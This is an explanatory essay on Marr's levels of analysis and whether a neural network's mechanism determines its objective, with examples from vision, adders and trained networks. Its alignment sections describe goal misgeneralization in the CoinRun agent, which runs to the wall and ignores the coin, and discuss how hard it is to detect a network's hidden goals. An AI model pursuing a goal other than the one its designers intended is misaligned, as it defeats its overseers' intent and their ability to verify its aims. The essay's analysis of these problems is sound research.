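# Marr's levels of analysis and whether a network's mechanism determines its objective

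## Marr's three levels and four things called an objective

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining systems that process information, such as a brain, a cash register or an artificial neural network. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the 1970s. Most readers know it from his book *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death. The scheme separates what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

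Could an investigator tell what a system is for from a complete account of its procedure and parts, or would they also have to look at its surroundings and the job it does there? Marr's examples came from vision and simple machines, but the same question now comes up for artificial networks, whose makers do not write the procedure themselves and want to know what aims, if any, it contains.

### What Marr found missing

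By the end of the 1930s physiologists could record from single nerve cells, and in the 1950s and 1960s this led to a series of striking discoveries. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fired hardest when a small dark disc moved in front of the eye. A frog would turn and snap at such a disc, so the cells looked like bug detectors. By 1972 Barlow held that describing what single cells do and how they influence one another was enough to understand what the nervous system does.

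In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalled sharing the excitement and then watching it fade. The 1970s brought no comparable discoveries, and none of the new recordings explained the function of the visual cortex. Marr was equally critical of his own work. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum is a memory for learning movements, in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He still thought something like this might be correct, but it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would have disappointed him in the same way, because people would still not know why it existed or how to build one out of simpler cells. He concluded that physiology described the behaviour of cells but did not explain it.

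He also wanted an analysis of the problem that the system solves. This computational level covers what the system computes and why computing that suits its task, though scholars still dispute exactly what belongs there. The algorithmic level, below it, covers the representations the system uses and the procedure that transforms them. The implementational level, at the bottom, is the physical realisation of both. Marr and Poggio (1976) had counted four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware for the particular mechanisms, such as adders and memories, that an algorithm is committed to.

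Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, traced the three levels to a paper he had written with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, in which the top level was the animal's behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. An observer can record behaviour, but saying what the animal is computing, and why, requires an argument about the problem it faces.

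### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket till. It does addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7. The till computes the same function whether it writes the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals.

Marr uses the rules of shopping to explain why a cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a basket should leave the price unchanged. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A customer who buys something and returns it for a refund should end up having spent zero. Mathematically, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr wrote that it is a theorem that they define addition.

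The four rules do not strictly determine ordinary addition, because adding on a clock face obeys them too. On a dial with 23 positions, numbered 0 to 22, 12 and 12 make 1, so a shop that billed this way would charge one penny for two items priced at 12 pence each. For prices in whole pennies, ordinary addition is the only operation that also obeys a fifth rule, that replacing an item with a more expensive one must always raise the bill. Like the other four, this rule comes from what shopkeepers and customers expect of a bill.

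At the algorithmic level, the till could add in different ways. It might store numbers as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column passes 9, or it might store them in binary, where thirty-seven is 100101, and use a different routine. The same algorithm can also run on different hardware. A child with a pencil may use the same carrying procedure as a till built from transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable noughts and crosses by the standard method.

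Hardware also affects which algorithm is sensible. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory will use a serial procedure called the fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates will compute the same transform optically.

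So different algorithms can carry out the same computation, and different machines can run the same algorithm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multiple realizability and treats it as a critical element of Marr's approach. It means that a computation doesn't determine the parts that implement it. The many ways of building a till illustrate this, but they don't settle whether one mechanism is compatible with several purposes.

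### Feathers and flight

Marr's most quoted remark seems to bear on the upward direction. He wrote that studying perception by studying only neurons is like "trying to understand bird flight by studying only ...". He said this cannot be done, because the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only after one understands aerodynamics.

Marr applied this to cells in the retina. Each cell responds to a small patch of the visual scene, its receptive field. Light excites the cell in some regions of the field and inhibits it in others. Marr granted that a physiologist can learn from the wiring how such a cell behaves. But he thought that explaining why the field is circular, and why its regions have the shapes they do, requires some of the mathematics of filtering an image.

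The remark is thus about understanding. Marr first said that an algorithm is easier to understand by starting from the problem than from the mechanism, then, within a few lines, made the stronger claim that starting from the neurons alone is hopeless. He did not say in either version that two birds with identical feathers, muscles and bones might differ in what their wings are for.

### A small trained network

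An artificial neural network is in effect a long formula. It consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Training sets the weights. A computer starts with random weights, runs examples through the network and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the right ones. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. People choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the units, but not the individual weights.

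Marr's scheme had no obvious place for this. Poggio later argued that engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithm the machine uses. He proposed adding two levels above computation, one for learning and one for evolution.

Like the cash register, the network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds, but it learned to do so through training. It takes two numbers between 0 and 22 and returns their sum on the 23-position dial. It has one layer of 512 hidden units and 23,552 weights. There are only 529 possible pairs of inputs, and in the main experiments the network trained on all of them.

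The mechanism is unusually tidy. Plot a hidden unit's 23 incoming weights in order and they trace a cosine wave at one of 11 frequencies; so do its 23 outgoing weights, with the starting point of the wave (its phase) doubled. Among units that share a frequency the phases spread evenly round the circle, and the errors of single units cancel. He and colleagues did the mathematics for units that square their input. In that case the units at a frequency ω together give each candidate answer j a score proportional to

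cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − j)).

The second factor is greatest when j is the correct sum. The first depends on the difference between the inputs and can almost wipe out the signal at a given frequency. Adding up all 11 frequencies at equal strength fixes this. For two different inputs, the correct sum then scores 5.25, the wrong answers 2x and 2y score 2.375 each, and every other number scores −0.5. He and colleagues call the result a flawed indicator function because it peaks at the correct sum but also has smaller peaks at 2x and 2y.

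### Four meanings of "objective"

Ask what this network's objective is, and there are at least four things the question could mean.

"Objective" could mean the function the network computes, which maps inputs to outputs. Here that function is addition on the dial, if we take the highest-scoring number as the network's answer.

The training objective, by contrast, is the quantity that training adjusted the weights to improve. The loss used by He and colleagues turns the 23 scores into probabilities and penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Two networks can answer all 529 pairs correctly, one putting probability 0.6 on the right answer each time and the other 0.99. They compute the same function, but their losses are about 0.51 and 0.01. Because the pattern in the weights is so regular, a person could also type in suitable cosine values by hand,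 and the resulting network would add correctly without having a training objective.

The task is what computing the function accomplishes in the system's environment. The classical Latin alphabet has 23 letters, so a network that adds on this dial can encipher Latin messages by shifting each letter a secret number of places. Connected to a turntable with 23 compartments, the network can use the same sums to track which compartment faces the door.

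The fourth meaning is a represented goal, an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of wanting to run the Boston marathon, which means having a mental state that orients behaviour towards whatever is likely to bring that about. The adding network takes in numbers and outputs scores, and no part of it stands for an outcome to bring about. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the point with a bottle cap, which its designer optimised to keep water in the bottle but which does not itself optimise for anything.

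Networks that act over time are harder to dismiss in this way. Hubinger and colleagues imagined one that learns to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. Its training would be equally consistent with reaching doors and with reaching red things. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the character generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), one agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

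In CoinRun, the training objective was the coin reward, and the designers' intended task was getting the coin. The computed function maps the screen image to a button press. It is unclear whether the network represented a goal. Its behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the tall wall", though further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the former. The behaviour also fits a set of habits with no representation of a destination. The reward formula alone doesn't explain the behaviour either. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels and kept the reward the same, the network went for the coin far more often.

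Writers who apply Marr's scheme often run these meanings together. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, describes the computational level as "the input-output mapping, the goal of the system", treating the two as the same. The *Open Encyclopedia* entry, on how researchers apply the levels to networks that learn from reward, puts the "task or objective function" at the top level, which merges the task with the training objective. This does little harm for a cash register, but it matters a good deal for the CoinRun network, where the coin and the right-hand wall are in different places.

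### Fixing and recovering

It is also easy to confuse whether a mechanism *fixes* an objective with whether an investigator can *recover* it. A mechanism fixes an objective if two systems with the same mechanism could not differ in that objective. An investigator can recover the objective if they can work it out from a description of the mechanism. Whether they can do so depends partly on their methods and background knowledge, but whether the mechanism fixes the objective does not depend on what anyone knows.

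Even if a network's mechanism determines its objective, we may not be able to recover the objective by studying the mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues considered trained networks that search through possible actions for the ones that score best by some internal criterion, and held that such a network's criterion is "determined entirely by its internal workings". If so, the mechanism fixes the criterion, but finding it is a separate task. The circuitry and contents of a conventional computer determine what it does next, yet Marr observed that someone who probes the machine and records single elements is unlikely to discern what a given element is doing.

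Part of the difficulty with networks is inference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates information that an investigator can read out of a network from information that the network uses. Language models, for instance, can encode grammatical properties that their training task never required. Similarly, an investigator who could read the coin's position from the CoinRun network's internal activity would not yet know whether the network used it. Disabling a part and observing what changes gives better evidence, but Hu and colleagues point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for the loss. The amount of work is also an obstacle. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), most current research on the inner workings of networks covers only fragments, so the complete account that the question presupposes is an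 idealisation for all but very small networks.

Even if a mechanism does not fix the objective, an investigator may still identify it correctly. An old adding machine might carry at 12 in its first column and at 20 in its second. Anyone who knows that twelve pence made a shilling and twenty shillings a pound will conclude that the machine was for British money, and will very probably be right. The gears need not fix the task for this guess to succeed, since an identical machine might have served as a stage prop or a teaching aid. But the guess does rely on knowledge of British money, which is not in the gears, and people who disagree about recovery disagree partly about how much of this kind of knowledge an investigator may use.

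### The claim in AI alignment

"Towards an Intentional Research Agenda", a short essay posted on the forum LessWrong by the user romeostevensit, brought the argument to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. GreaterWrong's *Intentionality* page, an index of forum posts, lists the essay under 23 August 2019.

The essay starts from Marr and claims that each level underdetermines the others. Many algorithms can serve a given goal, and an algorithm does not restrict which goals it can serve. The essay illustrates this by adapting Marr's feather example. Marr's point was that understanding a feather's structure requires aerodynamics, whereas the essay says that someone who had never seen a bird fly would have great trouble working out what a feather was for.

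The essay's main argument is an analogy with a society that has just invented computers and fears harmful programs. Its engineers try to protect it with chips hard-wired to run only good algorithms. romeostevensit suggested that this plan looks absurd because readers can see that hardware does not determine the algorithm. Alignment researchers may be making the same mistake one level up. Algorithms do not determine goals either, so however cleverly researchers combine them, they will not narrow the possible goals enough to give more than weak guarantees. The essay's remedy was to look for a theory of intentions comparable to information theory, with a smallest unit of intention and a way to measure the distance between two intentions.

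The essay does not separate fixing from recovering. The feather example is about recovery, since it concerns what an observer could work out. A reply in the discussion below the essay is closer to fixing, because it uses "underdetermination" for any case where two otherwise similar birds might in theory have different goals.

If a network's mechanism does not fix its objective, there is a limit to what inspecting the mechanism can reveal, even with better tools. A laboratory could know every weight and every step of the algorithm and still be unable to distinguish the network from an identical one with a different goal. How much this matters depends on which objective the laboratory is looking for. It could find the training objective in the training records, and the task by looking at where the network is used. The limit is most serious for a represented goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the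 Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes two ways of looking for goals in AI systems, watching behaviour and probing internal states, and counts the ability to notice goals that might otherwise go undetected among the key aims of alignment research. Behaviour can mislead, as it did in CoinRun for as long as the coin stayed by the wall. If internal states did not settle the goal either, investigators who had made full use of both methods could still be unable to tell which goal the network had.

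If the claim holds only for recovery, the goal is still in the network, but investigators need evidence from outside the network to identify it, such as the training levels or the jobs the network does.

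## What the computational level contains: four readings of Marr

Whether a complete account of a mechanism settles what is true at the computational level depends on what belongs at that level. Marr called it the level of "what the device does and why", but never defined it systematically. His summary table lists three questions under it: what the goal of the computation is, why it is appropriate, and what the logic of the strategy for carrying it out is. He died before saying exactly how these fit together, and philosophers have given incompatible answers.

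Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, criticise three readings and defend a fourth. The dispute is mostly about what counts as an explanation in cognitive science, but the readings also imply different answers about whether a mechanism determines its objective.

### A filter for finding edges

The usual test case is Marr's account of how the eye finds edges, such as the outline of a cup against a table. The eye starts with an image, in effect a grid of brightness values. A filter blurs the image slightly to remove noise, then finds where the brightness changes most steeply.

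Suppose the brightness along one row of the blurred image is 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 8. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, so the brightness changes fastest around the 5. The differences between those differences are 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. They are positive while the brightness rises faster and faster, negative while the rise levels off, and zero at the 5. The filter marks this zero-crossing.

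The formula for a whole image is ∇²G * I, where I is the image, G is a Gaussian blur (a weighted average in which nearby points count most) and ∇² is the Laplacian, a second derivative for two dimensions. Rumana explains in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* that the Laplacian saves work because it gives the same answer whichever way an edge runs. With most other derivatives, a system would have to repeat the calculation for each direction.

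Marr thought this formula specified precisely what the retina does. Yet he also warned, in a passage that Shagrir and Bechtel emphasize, that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we say why. Zero-crossings are features of an array of numbers rather than of physical objects such as cups, and they don't always coincide with physical edges, even in ordinary surroundings. Rumana points out that the filter misses rounded edges, where brightness changes gradually, and responds to glare where there is no edge.

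### A task described by what the signals represent

Most commentators hold that the computational level describes a task by what a system's inputs and outputs represent. The edge filter's inputs represent light intensities, and its outputs represent the edges of objects. On this standard reading, the computational level specifies what needs explaining, and the algorithmic level explains how the brain gets from one representation to the other.

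Whether the mechanism fixes the task then depends on what makes a signal represent one thing rather than another. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in the blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, suggested as a first approximation that a neural signal denotes something if it drives behaviour by correlating with that thing. If so, two identical retinas could represent different things, because their cells might correlate with different things in the world. If representation instead depended only on how a system's internal states relate to one another, identical retinas would have to represent the same things. The standard reading is compatible with either view, so it does not by itself settle whether the mechanism fixes the task.

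This reading is also doubtful as an account of Marr. Shagrir and Bechtel object that physiologists knew long before Marr began theorising that some cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines. If the computational level only restated that discovery, it would add nothing. Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers who read Marr this way, called the name "computational" misleading, as one would expect if the reading had left out the part that justifies the name.

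The physiologists' discovery is also relevant to recovery. They learned what the cells respond to by showing the eye edges and recording the cells' responses, rather than by inferring it from the wiring, so their evidence already included something outside the mechanism.

### Only the mathematical function

Frances Egan leaves representation out of the core of the theory. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, she argues that the central claim of a theory like Marr's is that the system computes a particular mathematical function. Mathematicians understood addition, integration and the Laplacian before anyone applied them to brains, and the functions themselves have nothing to do with light or seeing. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, Egan regards talk of edges as a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability people wanted to explain.

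Egan accepts that computing ∇²G * I would help an animal to see in only some environments, and that a full explanation of vision has to add facts about our own environment. But in her view these facts supplement a description that is neutral about the environment.

This seems to support the view that the mechanism determines the computational level. If that level contains only a function, then someone who knew every state of a device, and which state leads to which, should be able to write the function down. But Egan's account raises two difficulties.

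One is that physical states are not numbers. For Egan, a device adds if there is a mapping from its physical states to numbers on which the states for n and m together cause the state for n + m. But more than one mapping may work. Suppose every state of an adding device that stood for n now stands for 2ⁿ. The states for 3 and 4 now stand for 8 and 16. Together they still produce the state that used to stand for 7, which now stands for 128, and 8 times 16 is 128. Nothing inside the device has changed, but it now multiplies. Whether it adds or multiplies depends on how people use the symbols on its keys and display.

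Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the much stronger claim that every physical system computes every function. Egan notes that if this were true in the relevant sense, computational theories could not explain anything, and cites several replies. The relabelled adder example doesn't depend on such a strong claim, because 2ⁿ is an orderly way to read the states. Likewise, the small network trained to add on a dial adds only if we take its highest score as the answer.

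The other difficulty is error. Egan imagines someone who has drunk too much alcohol reaching for a cup and overshooting, because their motor system has miscalculated the distance between hand and cup. A physical description would include the alcohol, the altered neural firing and the arm's movement, but would not identify any of this as a mistake. She concludes that the ability to compute a function correctly is "not recoverable from the physical/causal details alone". The same applies to a pocket calculator, whose display limits the size of its sums although addition has no such limit. Saying that it performs addition but runs out of room goes beyond describing what its circuits do.

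So even on the most minimal reading, the mechanism determines the function only after someone has decided how to interpret its states and what counts as normal operation. These decisions add something to the mechanism, though less than specifying a task would.

### A sketch of the mechanism

Piccinini and Craver (2011) give the reading most favourable to mechanism in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*. They argue that when psychologists break an ability down into simpler abilities, they are sketching a mechanism and leaving out some of its structure. Filling in the missing structure turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. Shagrir and Bechtel report that Piccinini and Craver treat Marr's computational and algorithmic levels as sketches too. For example, "The till adds the digits in each column and carries" would be a sketch, and a drawing that also showed the gears would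 complete it.

If the computational level is an incomplete description of the mechanism, a complete description contains everything the computational level does. The mechanism alone then determines the computational level, whatever the surroundings are. An investigator could recover that level by leaving out detail, but would still have to work out which details to leave out.

Philosophers who favour this approach often also require models to meet the model-to-mechanism mapping constraint, or 3M. Zednik quotes David Kaplan and Carl Craver's version in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*. It requires the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations among the components. The aim is to separate models of how the brain actually does something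 from models of how it might.

Egan's reply relies on the system that holds the eyes still. People can keep their eyes at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the position somewhere. The evidence suggests that a network in the brainstem does this by integrating brief signals about the eyes' velocity into a steady signal about their position. It adds each new velocity signal to a running total, or subtracts it if the eyes are moving the other way.

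In Sebastian Seung's model of this network, every unit connects to every other and any of them can receive input. Only the state of the whole network represents the position of the eyes. The network's stable states form a line, and each point on the line corresponds to one eye position. A new pulse pushes the network off the line, and it then settles at a different point on it.

The variable "eye position" therefore corresponds to no component. A defender of 3M could answer that a collective state is an organisational feature. Egan replies that 3M then requires only that neurons somehow carry out the computation, which nobody had denied. She is willing to call her function descriptions "mechanism sketches" as long as nobody assumes that they explain only as placeholders for a later list of parts.

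This is a good reply to at least the strict form of 3M, but it does not show that the mechanism leaves the function undetermined. The line of stable states follows from the connections between the units, so an exact copy of the network would have the same line. The example does show how recovery can fail. No single unit stores the position of the eyes, so an investigator who catalogued the units one at a time would not find it.

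The sketch reading is a poor account of Marr's view. Marr wanted to understand perceptual tasks in a way "independent of the particular mechanisms and structures that implement them in our heads". Shagrir and Bechtel add that if any two of his levels belong together, the lower two do, since both concern what is inside the system, while the computational level concerns what is outside it.

### What and why: matching two images

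Shagrir and Bechtel take "what the device does and why" literally. They agree with Egan that the "what" is a mathematical function. The "why" consists of facts about the world that make this function suitable for the task. Their main example is stereo vision, the use of two eyes to judge depth.

A finger close to the nose appears in different positions in the two eyes' images, whereas a distant tree appears in nearly the same position in both. This difference in position is called disparity, and the brain can use it to estimate distance. But it first has to work out which points in the two images come from the same place.

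Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, illustrate the difficulty with four identical dots in each eye's view, labelled L1 to L4 and R1 to R4. Any left dot could match any right dot, so there are 16 possible pairs, of which four are correct and 12 are false targets. The images alone do not rule out the false targets. Marr writes, in a passage that Shagrir and Bechtel quote, that there is "no reason whatever why L1 should not match R3".

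Marr and Poggio solve the problem with two rules:

- **Uniqueness.** Each item in an image gets at most one disparity value, so a dot cannot have two partners.
- **Continuity.** Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere.

Suppose the dots are evenly spaced on a flat surface that faces the viewer, so that L1 belongs with R1, L2 with R2 and so on. If every dot must have exactly one partner, 24 arrangements remain. One of them pairs L1 with R3, L2 with R1, L3 with R4 and L4 with R2. These pairs have shifts of 2, −1, 1 and −2 places, so neighbouring dots would lie at very different depths, which breaks the continuity rule. Only the correct arrangement has the same shift for every pair.

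Both rules come from physics. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, which justifies uniqueness. Matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, which justifies continuity. Marr and Poggio were careful about where the rules apply, because the brightness at a point in an image may not belong to one physical place. When a goldfish swims in a bowl, for example, a single image point may receive light from both the fish and the glass. Sharp changes in brightness usually do belong to one place, which is one reason to find edges before matching.

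Marr and Poggio then built the rules into a network with one cell for each possible pair of dots. An active cell suppresses cells that match either of its dots to a different dot, and it excites neighbouring cells with the same disparity. The network settles into states that satisfy both rules. It worked on random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that each look like noise but form shapes at different depths when a viewer fuses them.

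Marr later decided, mainly from experiments on human perception, that the brain does not use this algorithm and that a different one, which he and Poggio published in 1979, was roughly right. The computational theory stayed the same even though the first mechanism was wrong, which is a problem for anyone who regards the theory as a sketch of the mechanism.

Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world where objects have spiky surfaces, so disparity changes abruptly almost everywhere. There might be no pairing that satisfied the continuity rule, and if there were one, there would be no particular reason to think it correct. A creature with the same network would apply the same rules, but doing so would not match points that belonged together. They say that its computation would lead, "if anything, to something else".

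On this reading, the mechanism does not determine the computational level, because that level includes facts about the world outside the network. The network's connections implement the two rules, but the smoothness of surfaces is a property of physical objects such as rocks and faces.

The example shows that a mechanism doesn't determine whether its computation *succeeds*. It is less clear whether the creature's task has changed too. If its ancestors had evolved among smooth objects and a spaceship had then moved it away, most people would say it was still trying to match points but doing it badly. But this judgement relies on the creature's history, which, like its surroundings, isn't part of the mechanism. The stereo network also has a task but no represented goal, so the example leaves open whether something like a plan to reach a coin could vary in the same way.

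Shagrir and Bechtel give the environment two roles, which correspond roughly to recovering and fixing. It helps scientists discover which function a system computes, because extracting it from neurons alone would be practically impossible. It also explains why computing that function suits the task. Better instruments could in principle make the first role unnecessary. Someone with a perfect wiring diagram of the stereo network could read both rules off its connections, but inferring smooth surfaces from those rules would be a guess, like inferring British money from the old adding machine's gears.

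Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, argues that for a function to suit a task, the relations between the cells must resemble the mathematical relations between the things the cells represent. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, apply this to the same eye-movement network that Egan uses. An eye that turns at 100 degrees a second for a tenth of a second moves 10 degrees. Its change in position is the integral of its velocity, so a network that integrates velocity signals will give the right position. Researchers discovered the function partly by using this relation. Recordings suggested that the network turned velocity signals into position signals, and researchers inferred that the operation was integration from how velocity and position are related in a real eye.

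### Rumana's alternative: meeting the constraints

Rumana agrees that a theory of vision has to explain why a mechanism suits its task, but thinks that Shagrir and Bechtel explain it wrongly. They match the mathematics of the mechanism with the mathematics of the world, which Rumana thinks confuses a task with one way of doing it. For example, computing the zero-crossings of ∇²G * I is one way to find edges, but modern machine vision tends to prefer another, the Canny detector. A good description of the task should allow both. There are also many imperfect solutions, each the best available under some limit on time or equipment, and the matching account does not specify which of them a mechanism has to resemble.

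Rumana also objects that the mechanism and the task in the edge example fit together suspiciously well. Marr inferred the task partly from what retinal cells respond to. He then worked out how the cells might be wired partly from his solution to that task, without direct evidence that they were wired that way, so the two were likely to match.

The barn owl is a cleaner case because experimenters chose the task. An owl sits on a perch in the dark. One speaker draws its gaze straight ahead, then another plays from somewhere to the side. The owl is correct if its first head movement brings its gaze to the second speaker. A sound from 30 degrees to the right reaches the right ear 66 microseconds before the left, and owls use this delay to aim within a degree or two. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, researchers traced the whole pathway from sound to head movement, and Rumana counts ten working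 parts in it.

To explain why the owl needs ten working parts, Rumana compares it with a minimal device that has two microphones on either side of an insulating block and motors to rotate it. The device needs only two parts, one to turn sound into electrical signals and one to turn the signals into movement. Rumana hypothesizes that the owl needs more because its brain has to concentrate the sound's location in the activity of a small cluster of neurons, so that it does not interfere with other demands on the muscles. The brain can concentrate or spread out the information only gradually, so six parts narrow it down and four spread it out again into a movement of the whole head. Rumana admits this is speculative, but it illustrates the general proposal that a mechanism suits a task when its features satisfy both the constraints the task imposes on any performer and those that come from the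 particular animal.

On this account, the mechanism does not determine the task. The experimenters could have required the owl to look 20 degrees to the left of the speaker for a response to count as correct. The same untrained owl, with the same ten parts, would excel at the original task and fail the new one.

Rumana's account is clear because it starts from a task that an experimenter has defined, but an owl hunting mice in a barn has no experimenter. Evolution or the owl's needs might determine what counts as success there, though a sceptic would say that nothing does. Trained networks are closer to the laboratory owl, since people choose what to reward. But as CoinRun showed, a network can end up doing something other than what those people intended.

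### Does a complete mechanism already presuppose a task?

Many philosophers hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. This objection threatens the whole question of whether a network's mechanism determines its objective. When a nerve cell fires, scientists can measure both the change in voltage across its membrane and the rise in sodium inside it, but only the voltage change is part of what they want to explain. Shagrir and Bechtel also mention the hundred-year effort to explain animal heat, which ended around 1930 when biologists realised that heat was a waste product. Research turned to ATP, the molecule in which cells store usable energy. Biologists had to consider what the animal needed before they could tell which regularities required a mechanism.

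Zednik goes further and treats both of Marr's questions, "what" and "why", as parts of mechanistic explanation. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a complete mechanism determines the task, because we need a task in mind to say where the mechanism begins and ends.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for brains, where somebody has to decide which cells belong to the visual system, but much less so for artificial networks. If "mechanism" means everything inside the system, nobody has to choose which parts to include. A person could copy all the weights of the dial-adding network and the layout of its units without knowing that it adds.

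Even where researchers do have to select, they may not need a full task to pick out a mechanism. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, argues that the relevant inputs and outputs are enough, without the rule that determines which outputs are correct. Rumana discusses a memory experiment by Saul Sternberg in which participants saw a list of numbers and then, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one lever if the test number had been on the list and another if it had not. If a participant misheard the instructions and swapped the levers, a neuroscientist could trace everything that happened between the sight of the number and the pull of the lever without discovering that every answer was wrong.

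Rumana concedes that this depends on what tasks are, and that many philosophers would define a task by the mechanism that performs it. They could say that a system's task is whatever it actually does. The mechanism would then fix the task, but the task would just be the computed function, and the participant who swapped the levers would have made no mistakes. Or they could say that the task is what evolution selected the mechanism to do, but then the task depends on history. Under either definition, the mechanism alone doesn't determine a task that the system can succeed or fail at.

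The objection is more useful as a warning about inferring a network's task from its mechanism. Researchers who publish a diagram of an "edge-detection circuit" have usually chosen the circuit's boundaries with edges in mind, so anyone who infers the task from the diagram is partly recovering the researchers' own assumption.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this line of thought to artificial networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the causal mechanisms inside it, and its practitioners often contrast it with studying behaviour from outside. Williams and colleagues think the contrast is misleading, because to understand what a part does, an investigator has to find out what it contributes to the whole network's behaviour. Internal structure explains something only once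 the investigator has shown that it affects the output.

This doesn't require any knowledge of the network's surroundings. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input and observe the output, so the mechanism determines its input-output behaviour. The surroundings become relevant when an investigator says that a part *represents* something. Williams and colleagues note that representations exploit correspondences between internal components and conditions outside the network. In CoinRun, an internal signal might rise as the character approaches the right-hand wall. The weights determine which inputs make the signal rise, but an investigator has to know about the game to say that the signal represents a wall.

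Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that every network has one true division into parts. An investigator who wants to control a network's outputs may divide it differently from one who wants to detect deception. The choice of division does not change the weights or the outputs, so it does not change the function the network computes. But it might matter for whether the network represents a goal, because the internal states an investigator finds depend on how they group the network's activity. Suppose one useful grouping of the CoinRun network contained a state that stood for the far end of the level, and an equally useful grouping contained only a set of habits. The weights alone might then not determine whether the network had a goal.

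How often such ties occur is an open question. Williams and colleagues judge divisions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. To test a grouping that contains a goal, an investigator could change the supposed goal state and see whether the character headed somewhere else. If it did so reliably and in unfamiliar levels, the grouping would be justified.

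## Thought experiments: the same mechanism in different surroundings

Philosophers often test whether a mechanism determines an objective by imagining two devices with the same mechanism in different surroundings. If the devices have different objectives, the mechanism alone does not determine the objective. The simplest case is a small circuit of a kind found in ordinary computers.

### An adder that runs out of room

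An 8-bit adder takes two numbers between 0 and 255, each written as eight binary digits, and returns a number in the same form. Given 200 and 100, it returns 44. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Their sum, 100101100, has nine digits, but the adder has room for only eight. It drops the leading 1, which is worth 256, leaving 00101100, which is 44.

In a till this is a mistake, because a customer with £3 of shopping would pay 44p. But suppose an engineer puts the same circuit in a camera mount that divides a full turn into 256 steps. Turning the camera 200 steps and then another 100 leaves it 44 steps past its starting point, so 44 is the right answer. The circuit is now adding modulo 256, just as the small trained network adds on its 23-position dial.

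Computers also use such circuits for negative numbers. By a common convention, a pattern that begins with 1 stands for its usual value minus 256, so 11001000 stands for −56. The adder's answer is then correct by ordinary addition, since −56 plus 100 is 44.

An investigator could list the circuit's output for all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. The true sum is 256 or more for 32,640 of these pairs, so nearly half the outputs are wrong for the shopkeeper, though all of them are right for the camera operator. The two agree on what the circuit outputs for every pair, so studying it further won't settle which outputs are errors.

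An engineer might add a warning light that comes on whenever the adder drops a digit. The light would be good evidence that somebody regarded overflow as a problem. But it is just another output, and on the camera mount the same signal could count full turns.

### Kripke's argument about rules

Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) against the kind of view that says a device's dispositions, meaning what it would do in each possible case, settle which function it is supposed to compute. His example concerns people rather than circuits.

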